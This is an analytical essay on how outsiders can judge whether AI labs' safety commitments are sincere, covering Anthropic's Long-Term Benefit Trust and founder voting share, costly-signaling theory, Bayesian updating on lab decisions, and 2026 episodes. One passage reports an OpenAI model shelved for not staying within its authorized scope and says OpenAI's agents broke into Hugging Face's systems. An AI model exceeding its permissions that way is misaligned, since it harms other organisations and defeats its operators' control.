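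The listing also affects employees. Those who weren't founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day. Some may now find it easier to object or resign because they no longer need the salary, while others who keep their shares can see from the daily price how much money caution could cost them.

On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The statement is some evidence of what Amodei intended that day, and outsiders can hold him to it. It is much weaker evidence of what a later chief executive would do when facing the same costs.

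The best reason to assign Anthropic a low a is that its founders have stayed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that all seven were still together five years after starting the company. This is reassuring only to the extent that a company's behavior depends on the particular people who lead it.

### How far individual leaders shape a company

In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tried to measure how much individual managers influence their companies. If a manager spends her whole career at one company, nobody can separate her influence from the company's habits, so they used data from 1969 to 1999 to follow about 500 top executives who had moved between large American companies and spent at least three years at each.

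Bertrand and Schoar first explained each company's decisions by its own long-run tendencies, the year and conditions such as its cash flow. They then added a separate term for each executive to see how much more of the variation they could explain. The share explained rose from about 25 to about 36 percent for the number of acquisitions a company made, and from about 72 to about 77 percent for its return on assets, a measure of profitability. Executives who differed from the norm in one job tended to differ in the same direction in the next. Bertrand and Schoar did not find this pattern at the new companies before these executives arrived, which suggests that the executives had not simply moved to companies that already behaved as they did.

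These results suggest that leaders may matter, but that most of a company's behavior has other causes. A leader's influence is also hard to isolate because boards choose new leaders with goals in mind. A board that wants to expand may hire an executive known for buying companies, and the acquisitions that follow will look like her personal style.

In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied how company policies changed after a chief executive left. When the reason was unrelated to the company's direction, such as death or illness, policies changed no more than usual. They changed more than usual when the board may have wanted a change. A new leader may therefore bring about a change that the board had already decided it wanted.

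An outsider watching a lab may then have less reason to worry about a founder's sudden illness than about an orderly handover to someone with a different record. But neither study covered AI labs or decisions about safety, and most of the executives in them were hired managers. A founder who controls a company's votes probably has more influence than a hired manager and less to fear from a board that disagrees.

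### Changes of intention without a change of leader

Google's promise about weapons shows that a policy can lapse even when the leader stays. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. That June the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that listed uses of AI Google would not pursue, including for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. On February 4, 2025, Google published new principles without the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, defended the change by arguing that democracies should win the worldwide competition to lead in AI.

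Pichai was chief executive both when Google promised in 2018 not to work on weapons and when it dropped that promise, so counting departures would not have warned an outsider that the promise was at risk. He may have sincerely opposed weapons work in 2018 and changed his mind as the world changed. He may also have made the promise mainly to calm his staff, and dropped it once they had less power to make trouble. In that case his motive never changed, and an outsider who took the promise as evidence of sincerity was wrong from the start.

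The political scientist Sebastian Rosato makes a similar argument about states in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), where he argues that a great power can rarely be confident that another's intentions are peaceful. Few people know those intentions and they have reasons to hide them, so rivals have to rely on indirect evidence such as a state's ideology, its institutions or the weapons it buys. Peaceful and aggressive states can look alike in all of these. Even a government that knew another's intentions today could not be confident about them in ten years, because new leaders may take over and current ones may respond to new circumstances. Rosato concludes that great powers will keep competing for security.

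The first half of this argument is weaker for labs than for states, because researchers who leave a lab sometimes talk, courts can order a company to hand over documents, and regulators can demand access that no great power would grant a rival. The second half applies at least as well to labs. OpenAI removed its chief executive, reinstated him and replaced most of its board in less than a week.

Other scholars of international relations reply that states don't need confidence to act sensibly. Charles Glaser argues in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that assuming the worst is also risky. A state that arms itself against a neighbor that only wanted to be safe may frighten that neighbor into arming too, and end up less secure. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), treats trust as a matter of probability. Cooperation makes sense when the other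 side is likely enough to return it, and the required likelihood depends on the value of each outcome.

The recruit's choice has the same structure. Suppose she would do an amount of good G by joining a sincere lab, an amount of harm H by joining a self-interested one, and neither by staying away. Joining is worthwhile when pG > (1 - p)H, or p > H/(G + H). If the good and the harm are equally large, she needs a probability above 0.5. The lab that starts at 0.9 in the table falls below that between the fourth and fifth years. If the harm is three times as large as the good, she needs a probability above 0.75, and the lab falls below that during the second year. If the harm is a third as large as the good, she needs a probability above 0.25, and the lab approaches that level but never reaches it.

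Rosato's argument therefore gives the recruit a reason to reconsider at set times, but not necessarily a reason to stay away. It matters more to a funder or an endorser, who makes a single decision that has to hold for years. They would benefit if a lab could make its present intentions last.

### Structures that bind successors

Some labs have tried to do this by giving people outside management the power to choose who runs the company. OpenAI's nonprofit board had that power in 2023, but its attempt to use it failed. In October 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to reorganize with its nonprofit still in control. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if this structure got in the way of a stock-market listing, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

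The law leaves the directors of a public benefit corporation largely free to balance its mission against profit. Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was meant to influence who its directors are. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a class of stock, Class T, that gives the trustees the power to elect a growing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that power increased as the company reached certain dates and funding levels.

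The Trust has five seats for trustees. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and Anthropic (2026) says trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so and replace any who refused.

Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of Anthropic's board only in 2026. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston cites Anthropic's April 14 announcement that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had created that majority. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant by October 7, which left three directors from the Trust and three from the stockholders. Amodei, the chief executive,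 could break ties, so he would have decided any vote that split the board along those lines.

The stock-market listing changed the arrangement again. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven founders and carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters. A majority of the founders directs that share, so any four of them can outvote all public investors combined. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders previously had no extra votes and described the plan as protection from shareholder pressure.

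The Trust still nominates four of the seven directors, a majority. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that it fills only three of those seats on its own. Appointing or removing the fourth director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

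If the Trust wanted a new chief executive and the three directors elected by stockholders were opposed, it would need the votes of all four of its own nominees. If one of the three nominees it controls refused, the Trust could replace that director. If the fourth refused, the Trust would need the founders' help to remove a director who was protecting one of them. The fourth director might well vote with the Trust anyway, but outsiders would have to rely on that director's judgment, because the Trust could not enforce its decision.

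### What could override the Trust

Outsiders have struggled to establish how secure even these powers are. Fortune describes a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust. The charter that loops examined before the listing had no such provision, and it allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only if the Trust agreed. So loops inferred that any way to dissolve the Trust must be in the separate agreement that governs it, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed on October 22, four days before Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement.

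According to thezvi, the founders have been able to overrule the Trust since the listing, but only if enough employees side with them. The employees vote through another special class of stock, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The Trust therefore protects the company's mission much better against outside investors than against founders and staff acting together, as they did at OpenAI in 2023 when they reversed the board's decision.

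*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew a similar lesson from OpenAI, warning against assuming that power within an AI company follows what is on paper. Trustees who rarely meet the staff and depend on management for information may have the legal right to act and still not know when to do so.

An Anthropic employee has defended the Trust against this criticism. He says that the trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and that the company consults them about changes to its safety framework. In his view the Trust is a backstop for the mission and should not manage the company day to day. He has written that he would quit if Anthropic abolished it without a good replacement. The critic who argued with him at most length accepted that the Trust had strong legal powers, but thought that Anthropic's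 leaders had much more influence over it in practice than those powers suggest. He added that overseeing a technology this dangerous requires far more than is normal for a corporate board.

That critic proposed several changes. The Trust could hire its own full-time staff, including a safety researcher who would work inside Anthropic and report to the trustees. Anthropic would not be able to fire this researcher, who would own no shares in the company. At least one trustee could work full time and spend much of it talking to employees and outside experts. The Trust could also choose directors without telling management whom it was considering, although the critic thought the drawbacks might outweigh the benefits.

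Another of his proposals would take almost no effort. Amodei could tell his employees that he would not maneuver against the board if it tried to remove him, and that they should not do so on his behalf. The promise would not be legally binding, but much of his power comes from his staff's loyalty, and he would find it harder to call on that loyalty after telling them this.

None of these changes would help much if the trustees were too close to the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left later that year to become Anthropic's Chief Global Affairs Officer. A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if she owns no shares, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee. A rule that made former trustees wait some years before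 joining Anthropic would remove that reason.

CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the Trust in October. Its other members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. They are experienced, but thezvi thinks the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its choice of directors raises the same doubt. Besides Narasimhan, they include Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

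The critic who wanted full-time trustees still considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AI that matches human abilities, though he added that this was not a very high bar. His reason was his opinion of Amodei and the other executives, not the Trust, and he said that opinion rested partly on personal connections and private knowledge. An outsider who shares his view is relying on evidence about a few people. That evidence may be good, but it loses its value when those people leave or change, and someone without his connections can't check it.

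Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure. Once most of them have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. This makes it harder for a new owner to replace the whole board at once. thezvi notes that the Trust will then have the largest say in who runs the company. By then the current trustees may have left too, and outsiders will have to judge successors who have not yet been appointed.

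## What a lab's costly choices show about its motives

A self-interested lab leader can say that safety comes first as easily as a sincere one can, so outsiders look for choices that require the lab to give something up. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why such choices can be informative. An employer who can't see how able an applicant is can still see whether she has a degree. If able people find studying easier, a degree can be evidence of ability even when the course taught nothing useful, because less able people would have found it too hard to be worth finishing.

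The same reasoning applies to a lab that delays a model. Suppose a delay costs any lab $100 million in sales. A self-interested lab bears the whole loss, but a sincere lab also values the extra safety. If it values that safety at $60 million, its net loss is only $40 million. What outsiders can learn from the delay then depends on how much the lab gains from being thought sincere, through recruits, customers and friendlier regulators.

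| Value of being thought sincere | Sincere lab | Self-interested lab | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Releases | Releases | Nothing |
| $70 million | Delays | Releases | Which kind of lab it is |
| $150 million | Delays | Delays | Nothing |

The delay reveals the lab's motive only if being thought sincere is worth more than the delay costs a sincere lab and less than it costs a self-interested one. A large cost is therefore not enough, since a lab could give up $100 million in sales and reveal nothing if a reputation for caution were worth $150 million to it.

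Outsiders partly determine how much a lab gains from that reputation. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that governments and nonprofits influence how companies behave by demanding transparency. If customers and recruits reward cautious labs, self-interested labs will have more reason to act cautiously. That may be good for safety, but it makes it harder to tell self-interested labs from sincere ones.

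A self-interested lab has less reason to pay for something it expects nobody to notice, because it can't count on a better reputation in return. So if an internal email showed that executives had paid for a test they never advertised, that test would be better evidence of sincerity than an equally expensive one announced in a press release.

### How much one act should change an outsider's mind

Real choices rarely separate the two kinds of lab completely. Sincere labs sometimes do the careless thing and self-interested labs sometimes do the careful one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. If *p* is the probability that a lab is sincere before the act, and the act has probability *x* for a sincere lab and *y* for a self-interested one, the probability afterward is:

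px / (px + (1 - p)y)

Suppose an outsider starts with a 0.5 probability that a lab is sincere. She thinks a sincere lab would delay a model with probability 0.6 and a self-interested lab with probability 0.3. If the lab delays, her belief that it is sincere rises to 0.67. But if the delay is also profitable, perhaps because large customers want a more reliable product, a self-interested lab might delay with probability 0.55, and her belief would rise only to 0.52.

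An act's value as evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second. An act that sincere labs perform 6 percent of the time and self-interested labs 3 percent is as informative as the first delay, though much rarer.

Releasing the model is evidence too. In the first case, a sincere lab releases with probability 0.4 and a self-interested lab with probability 0.7, so a release lowers her belief that the lab is sincere from 0.5 to 0.36. Someone who counts a lab's sacrifices but ignores the times it chose not to make one will overestimate its sincerity.

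It is hard to estimate how likely sincere and self-interested leaders each are to delay. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that it seemed hard to get a reliable signal from a lab's leaders, because until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten humanity's survival, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast and raising money now to do good later. A sincere leader may refuse to delay because they accept that argument, while a self-interested leader can use it as an excuse. The more often sincere leaders accept it, the less an outsider can learn from who delays.

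In making his case for Anthropic, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a lab can reduce risk by developing safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt, and that a company that acts skillfully can get large safety benefits at very little cost. He also hopes that responsible labs will attract better recruits, pressing other labs to become more responsible. If he is right, the strategy may reduce risk a great deal, but cheap measures that help with recruitment are weak evidence of motive. He acknowledges that some people regard Anthropic's methods for training models to behave well as commercial innovations, because they also make the models more useful.

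### Four ways to make a promise costly

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies signaling theory to AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published it while Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board. The paper is mainly about how governments can avoid misreading one another, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models.

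*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts its four mechanisms by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does next.

| | The sender pays whatever it does next | The price depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| The sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

A lab ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models, because skipping the tests would then damage its reputation. It sinks costs when it builds a testing facility whose price it can't recover. It takes on installment costs when it accepts a continuing expense, such as a system that accounts for how it uses its computer chips. It pays reducible costs when it spends money now that it can recover later by doing what it promised. CSET's examples include research on models whose workings people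 can interpret. Quek compares reducible costs to packing your bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel, since packing is a nuisance but makes the move easier.

One action can combine several mechanisms. The United States might build a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally. Quek treats the construction as a sunk cost and the upkeep as an installment cost. Unlike sunk costs, installments may stop, so Quek suggests that a sender may need to tie its hands to make the later payments believable.

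Whether outsiders need to know a lab's motive depends on the type of cost. Sunk costs don't make a promise easier to keep or harder to break, so they are informative only because they suggest what kind of lab would have paid them. Tied hands and reducible costs also change the lab's incentives. If breaking a promise would cost a lab $500 million, or if it has already built tools that make testing cheap, even a self-interested lab has more reason to keep its word. Outsiders can then expect better conduct without having learned anything about the lab's sincerity.

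### Which signals people believe

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 in experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The average ratings were:

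| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low-cost threat was more believable than a free one under only one of the four mechanisms, reducible costs. Quek thinks this fits a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender wasn't willing to send a stronger one. High costs made threats clearly more believable under every mechanism except installments. There the difference between a high cost and no cost was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because people discount future payments.

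If a lab wants the public to believe its promises, it might therefore do better to invest in tools that make them cheaper to keep than to take on a long series of small expenses. But Quek measured what people find believable, which can differ from what is true. He also told participants exactly what each threat cost, whereas outsiders have to guess what a lab gives up. In his earlier experiments, signals were informative because people who were more determined to fight were more likely to pay for one, but the people who received a signal were no more likely to back down than those who received none.

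### The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two attempts by labs to show that they took safety seriously. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card alongside GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested it. They thought the document was useful to researchers but less successful as a signal, because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it and pushed other companies to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. The report classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and said that giving it up had made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

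Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but did not release Claude until March 2023, according to NDTV. Amodei said the company had worried that an earlier release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he estimates that the delay probably gained the world a few months and says Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

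Anthropic's loss from the delay turned out to be large, but what that shows about its motives depends on how much its leaders expected to lose when they decided. In 2022 few people foresaw that a chatbot would become one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and OpenAI itself presented ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic may have expected to give up only modest publicity. If so, the delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than the eventual loss suggests. Anthropic could also have ended the delay at any time, which is the weakness Quek describes in installment costs.

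The delay may not have slowed the race much either. One critic's best guess, which he gave only about a 30 percent chance, was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If he was right, Anthropic's choice did less good than Amodei believes, though it was still evidence of what Anthropic wanted.

Altman objected to the comparison. According to Futurism, he said in an email that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's handling of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how the public can understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI, though she later told the board she wished she had phrased some things better.

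Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. Tasha McCauley, then also a director, discussed the episode in her 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman had lied to a fellow director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner gone. Someone familiar with Altman's view said he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the court dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims were not about how Altman had treated Toner.

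The paper alone doesn't explain Altman's dismissal that November. Robison (2023) reports that Toner said the board acted because it no longer trusted him, not to slow OpenAI down. People familiar with the board's thinking said the attempt to remove her was one of several incidents that convinced the directors they couldn't supervise him.

The quarrel suggests that OpenAI greatly valued being thought sincere, since a few pages in an academic report were enough to alarm its chief executive. If a reputation for sincerity is that valuable, even an insincere lab has reason to make sacrifices for it, so outsiders should be more cautious about interpreting any lab's sacrifices, including Anthropic's. The board had also relied on a costly signal. One commentator pointed out that Altman had helped create a structure that let the directors fire him, which seemed a strange thing for an insincere man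 to do. The commentator thought Altman had been sincere then and came to believe, just as sincerely, that the mission required him to be in control.

After firing Altman, OpenAI's board offered his job to Amodei and raised the possibility of merging the two companies, but Amodei declined both. Dubach calls this the most expensive signal Amodei could have sent that his concern for safety was more than branding. But an ambitious founder might have refused too. Amodei already ran a fast-growing company, and OpenAI was losing the support of nearly all its employees, so its valuation overstates what he gave up.

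### Three decisions in 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The company stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. The department also made a more serious threat, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could force defense contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. It carried out that threat, and Anthropic sued.

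A sincere lab might refuse because it believes these uses are dangerous, but a self-interested lab could also have had reasons to refuse. Anthropic markets itself as trustworthy, some of its researchers might have resigned if it had agreed, and foreign customers might like a supplier that can say no to the US government. However, Anthropic knew about the threatened label before it gave its final answer, and the label put more business at risk than the contract was worth. If an outsider thinks a sincere lab was twice as likely as a self-interested one to refuse, the refusal raises her probability that Anthropic is sincere from 0.5 to 0.67.

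The refusal suggests that Anthropic's leaders cared about those two limits, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up revenue to prevent every kind of catastrophe. That same month, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its safety framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. An outsider who counts the refusal in Anthropic's favor should also estimate how likely each kind of lab was to drop the pledge.

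The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned, which outsiders can't easily estimate. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it probably lost less than a company with nothing else on the market would have.

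If OpenAI's leaders shelved the model because they feared what it might do, they acted as one would hope a sincere lab with working safety tests would. But a self-interested business also has reason not to release software that exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and a second such incident involving a public product could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. Perhaps a sincere lab would have shelved the model with probability 0.9 and a self-interested one with probability 0.8. An outsider who started with a 0.5 probability that OpenAI was sincere should then raise it only to 0.53. Had OpenAI released the model despite the tests, she should have lowered it to 0.33. She should be glad that the tests changed the decision, but she has learned little about whether OpenAI acted from sincerity or self-interest.

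In the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in the labs, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whether or not anyone else joined, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. His promise was welcome if embedded evaluators reduce risk, but a pledge that a competitor can match so quickly may not require much sacrifice.

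The other two proposals would require little sacrifice from Anthropic unless its competitors agreed to them, and its critics see self-interest here. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening the public to obtain regulations that would serve its interests. A leading AI company might benefit from rules that slow everyone down, since they could preserve its position and burden smaller companies that can't afford large compliance departments.

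A sincere lab would also want rules that bind its competitors. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire the people who want to work at the frontier. Sincere and self-interested labs might therefore both support a common slowdown, so a lab's call for one is weak evidence of its motives. The details of the rules it supports are better evidence. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed a California law that puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is an odd choice for a company trying to crush start-ups. The endorsement is somewhat more consistent with wanting to burden rivals of its own size, though Anthropic bears the same duties.

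Amodei's warnings about AI could hurt Anthropic by turning the public against the industry, and the more they hurt the company, the stronger the evidence that he is sincere. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei said he didn't think warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. He blamed a distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry that goes back decades. If he is right, the warnings have hurt Anthropic less than his critics in the industry assume, and are weaker evidence of sincerity.

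### Twenty acts or one strategy

None of these decisions comes close to establishing a lab's motives, which is one reason to look at many of them together. Karnofsky advises judging a lab by its whole record, in comparison with other companies that are trying to succeed, because he thinks promises hold up poorly over time. He told 80,000 Hours that a company may later conclude that a particular promise was a mistake, and that people will disagree about whether it was. He thinks labs are unwise to make ironclad promises at all. He says he feels comfortable making the broader judgment about Anthropic partly because he knows its founders extremely well, an advantage few outsiders share.

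Many weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each of the twenty responsible acts on Karnofsky's list is 1.2 times as likely from a sincere lab as from a self-interested one. If an outsider starts out thinking a lab is 50% likely to be sincere, a single act would raise her estimate to 55%. But if the acts are independent, she can multiply the ratios, and all twenty together are about 38 times as likely from a sincere lab, which raises her estimate to 97%.

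The calculation fails if the acts have a common cause. Suppose a self-interested lab builds a brand around safety. It will then publish its tests, hire respected researchers, speak about the dangers and support some regulation, all for the same commercial reason. Once an outsider can tell that the lab has adopted this brand, she should expect the remaining acts. If one strategy explains all twenty acts, she should count them as one, and her belief rises only to 0.55. If they fall into five independent groups of four, it rises to 0.71.

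An outsider usually won't know whether a lab has a brand strategy, but she can include that uncertainty in her calculation. Suppose a sincere lab performs each act with probability 0.6 and an ordinary self-interested lab with probability 0.5, which again gives a ratio of 1.2. Suppose also that some self-interested labs imitate sincere ones perfectly, so they too perform each act with probability 0.6. If only one self-interested lab in ten is an imitator, seeing a lab perform all twenty of twenty acts raises her belief that it is sincere to 0.89 instead of 0.97. If half are imitators, her belief rises to 0.66.

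More acts of the same kind would hardly help. Imitators make up half of all self-interested labs, and a long record of such acts rules out the ordinary self-interested labs but not the imitators, so no number of them could raise her belief above 0.67. To go higher, she needs to see an act that an imitator would refuse to perform.

Two decisions seven years apart show how hard it can be to tell whether acts are independent. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 at first, releasing the model in stages. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued publicly for this approach, and that Amodei led the research team that built the model. Both later helped found Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security holes. *The Deferral Trap*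 describes how the company published a 244-page account of the model but gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defenses first.

Both decisions may look like the same conviction to someone who trusts Clark and Amodei, and that person may be impressed that it lasted from one company to another. Someone who distrusts them can see a repeated publicity technique, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. On either reading the decisions share a cause, so the second adds less evidence than it would if different people had made it for unrelated reasons. The skeptical title about affordable promises also suggests looking for a promise that Anthropic kept when it couldn't easily afford to.

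Anthropic's refusal to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude is better evidence of its motives than another published safety test. A lab concerned only with its brand might show some defiance, but it would be less likely to risk its business with every defense contractor. Embarrassing disclosures are useful evidence for the same reason. A lab that reports a serious failure nobody outside would have discovered damages its own reputation, although it can also become known for its candor.

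An outsider also needs to know who compiled the list. Given Karnofsky's stake in Anthropic, his twenty examples are presumably ones that reflect well on the company. Suppose the lab had forty chances to act responsibly and took only the twenty he lists. With the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, each failure is 0.8 times as likely from a sincere lab as from an insincere one. The twenty failures outweigh the twenty successes, and if all forty are independent, her belief that the lab is sincere falls from 0.5 to 0.31. Samin's list of Anthropic's broken promises has the opposite bias and needs the same correction.

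An outsider could reduce the risk of cherry-picking by choosing which occasions to examine before looking at what the lab did. She might take every major model release, every revision of the safety framework and every public position on an AI bill over three years, and record what the lab did each time. Comparing labs on the same occasions would also show which acts are common throughout the industry and are therefore weak evidence about any one company's motives. Even then, a good record would partly reflect the lab's circumstances, because a lab whose customers pay for caution will have a better record than an equally self-interested lab whose customers don't.

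Someone without the time or knowledge to do this can take Karnofsky's other option and trust no AI company. A researcher who does so can work at a university or an independent testing group. Her work may still depend on what the labs let her see, but she does not have to believe their leaders are sincere.

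## Why good motives do not settle how much risk a lab creates

An outsider who is almost certain that a lab is sincere still doesn't know how dangerous it is. If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, its makers' good intentions don't reduce the harm. Sincere people can misjudge a danger, prefer the conclusions that suit them or be careless, so a sincere lab can cause a catastrophe. And if outside constraints are strong enough to block dangerous acts or make them unprofitable, even a lab that cares only about itself may behave safely.

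A lab's motive may still be relevant to risk, even if it doesn't settle how much risk the lab creates. Doctors ask about smoking when they assess the risk of lung cancer, although smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. How much a lab's motive matters depends on how often sincere labs make serious mistakes and how well outside constraints work on insincere ones.

### How sincere people cause harm

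In the argument over Samin's post, one commenter urged Anthropic's staff to keep two possibilities in mind. The company's leaders might still be pursuing its mission, with good reasons that outsiders hadn't heard. Or they might have stopped reliably pursuing it and be using their persuasiveness and private information to convince the staff otherwise. Another commenter thought a coordinated deception extremely implausible, partly because Anthropic employs many people who quit OpenAI in protest at that kind of behavior.

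That commenter was more worried that the company harmed its mission even though its leaders meant well. The leaders might have mistaken or biased beliefs about what would help, or describe events selectively in their own favor without feeling that they were deceiving anyone. Employees who cared less about the mission might act without enough supervision. Others might pursue a good goal incompetently, or fail to consider a consequence they would have recognized as bad. In a large organization, some tasks also get forgotten without anyone being clearly to blame.

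Samin replied that this list was closer to his view than either of the two possibilities. He and the commenter still disagreed about how much was wrong at Anthropic, but neither needed to show that its leaders were lying. More sincerity would do little about most of the items. A manager who cares deeply about safety may check her team's work more often, but she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know she is making.

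The most dangerous mistake a lab could make might be misjudging how large the danger is. The commenter who called trusting a company a type error also wrote that Anthropic's leaders were far less worried than he was about AI systems pursuing goals of their own. He thought that if the evidence was ambiguous, they would be much more likely than he would to keep building more powerful models. He added that this had nothing to do with whether they were honest.

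Two people with the same values can disagree about whether to continue a project. Suppose both would stop if it had more than a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster. One puts the chance at 1 percent and would continue, while the other puts it at 10 percent and would stop. An outsider could confirm that the first person is sincere and still not know which estimate is right.

Critics of a lab can be sincerely wrong too. The same commenter thought Anthropic's leaders had sometimes made the right decision where safety-minded staff would have objected. He also thought it was probably good that the company had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities.

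GPT-3 shows how hard it can be to judge the effect of a well-meant decision. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei recognized in 2019 that larger language models might worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about. He argued that OpenAI should therefore build them as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because a lead over less careful competitors would give it time to make the models safe. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and DeepMind then put more resources into large language models. Researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same, though the very large investments came only after ChatGPT.

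One critic of Anthropic's founders concludes that they in effect sped up the race they feared. Amodei's team had expected other companies to build models like GPT-3 soon anyway. The critic replies that no other company was ready to spend so much on them, and Hao reaches a similar view. Nobody can rerun those years without GPT-3, so we may never know who is right, even if everyone agreed that Amodei had been sincere.

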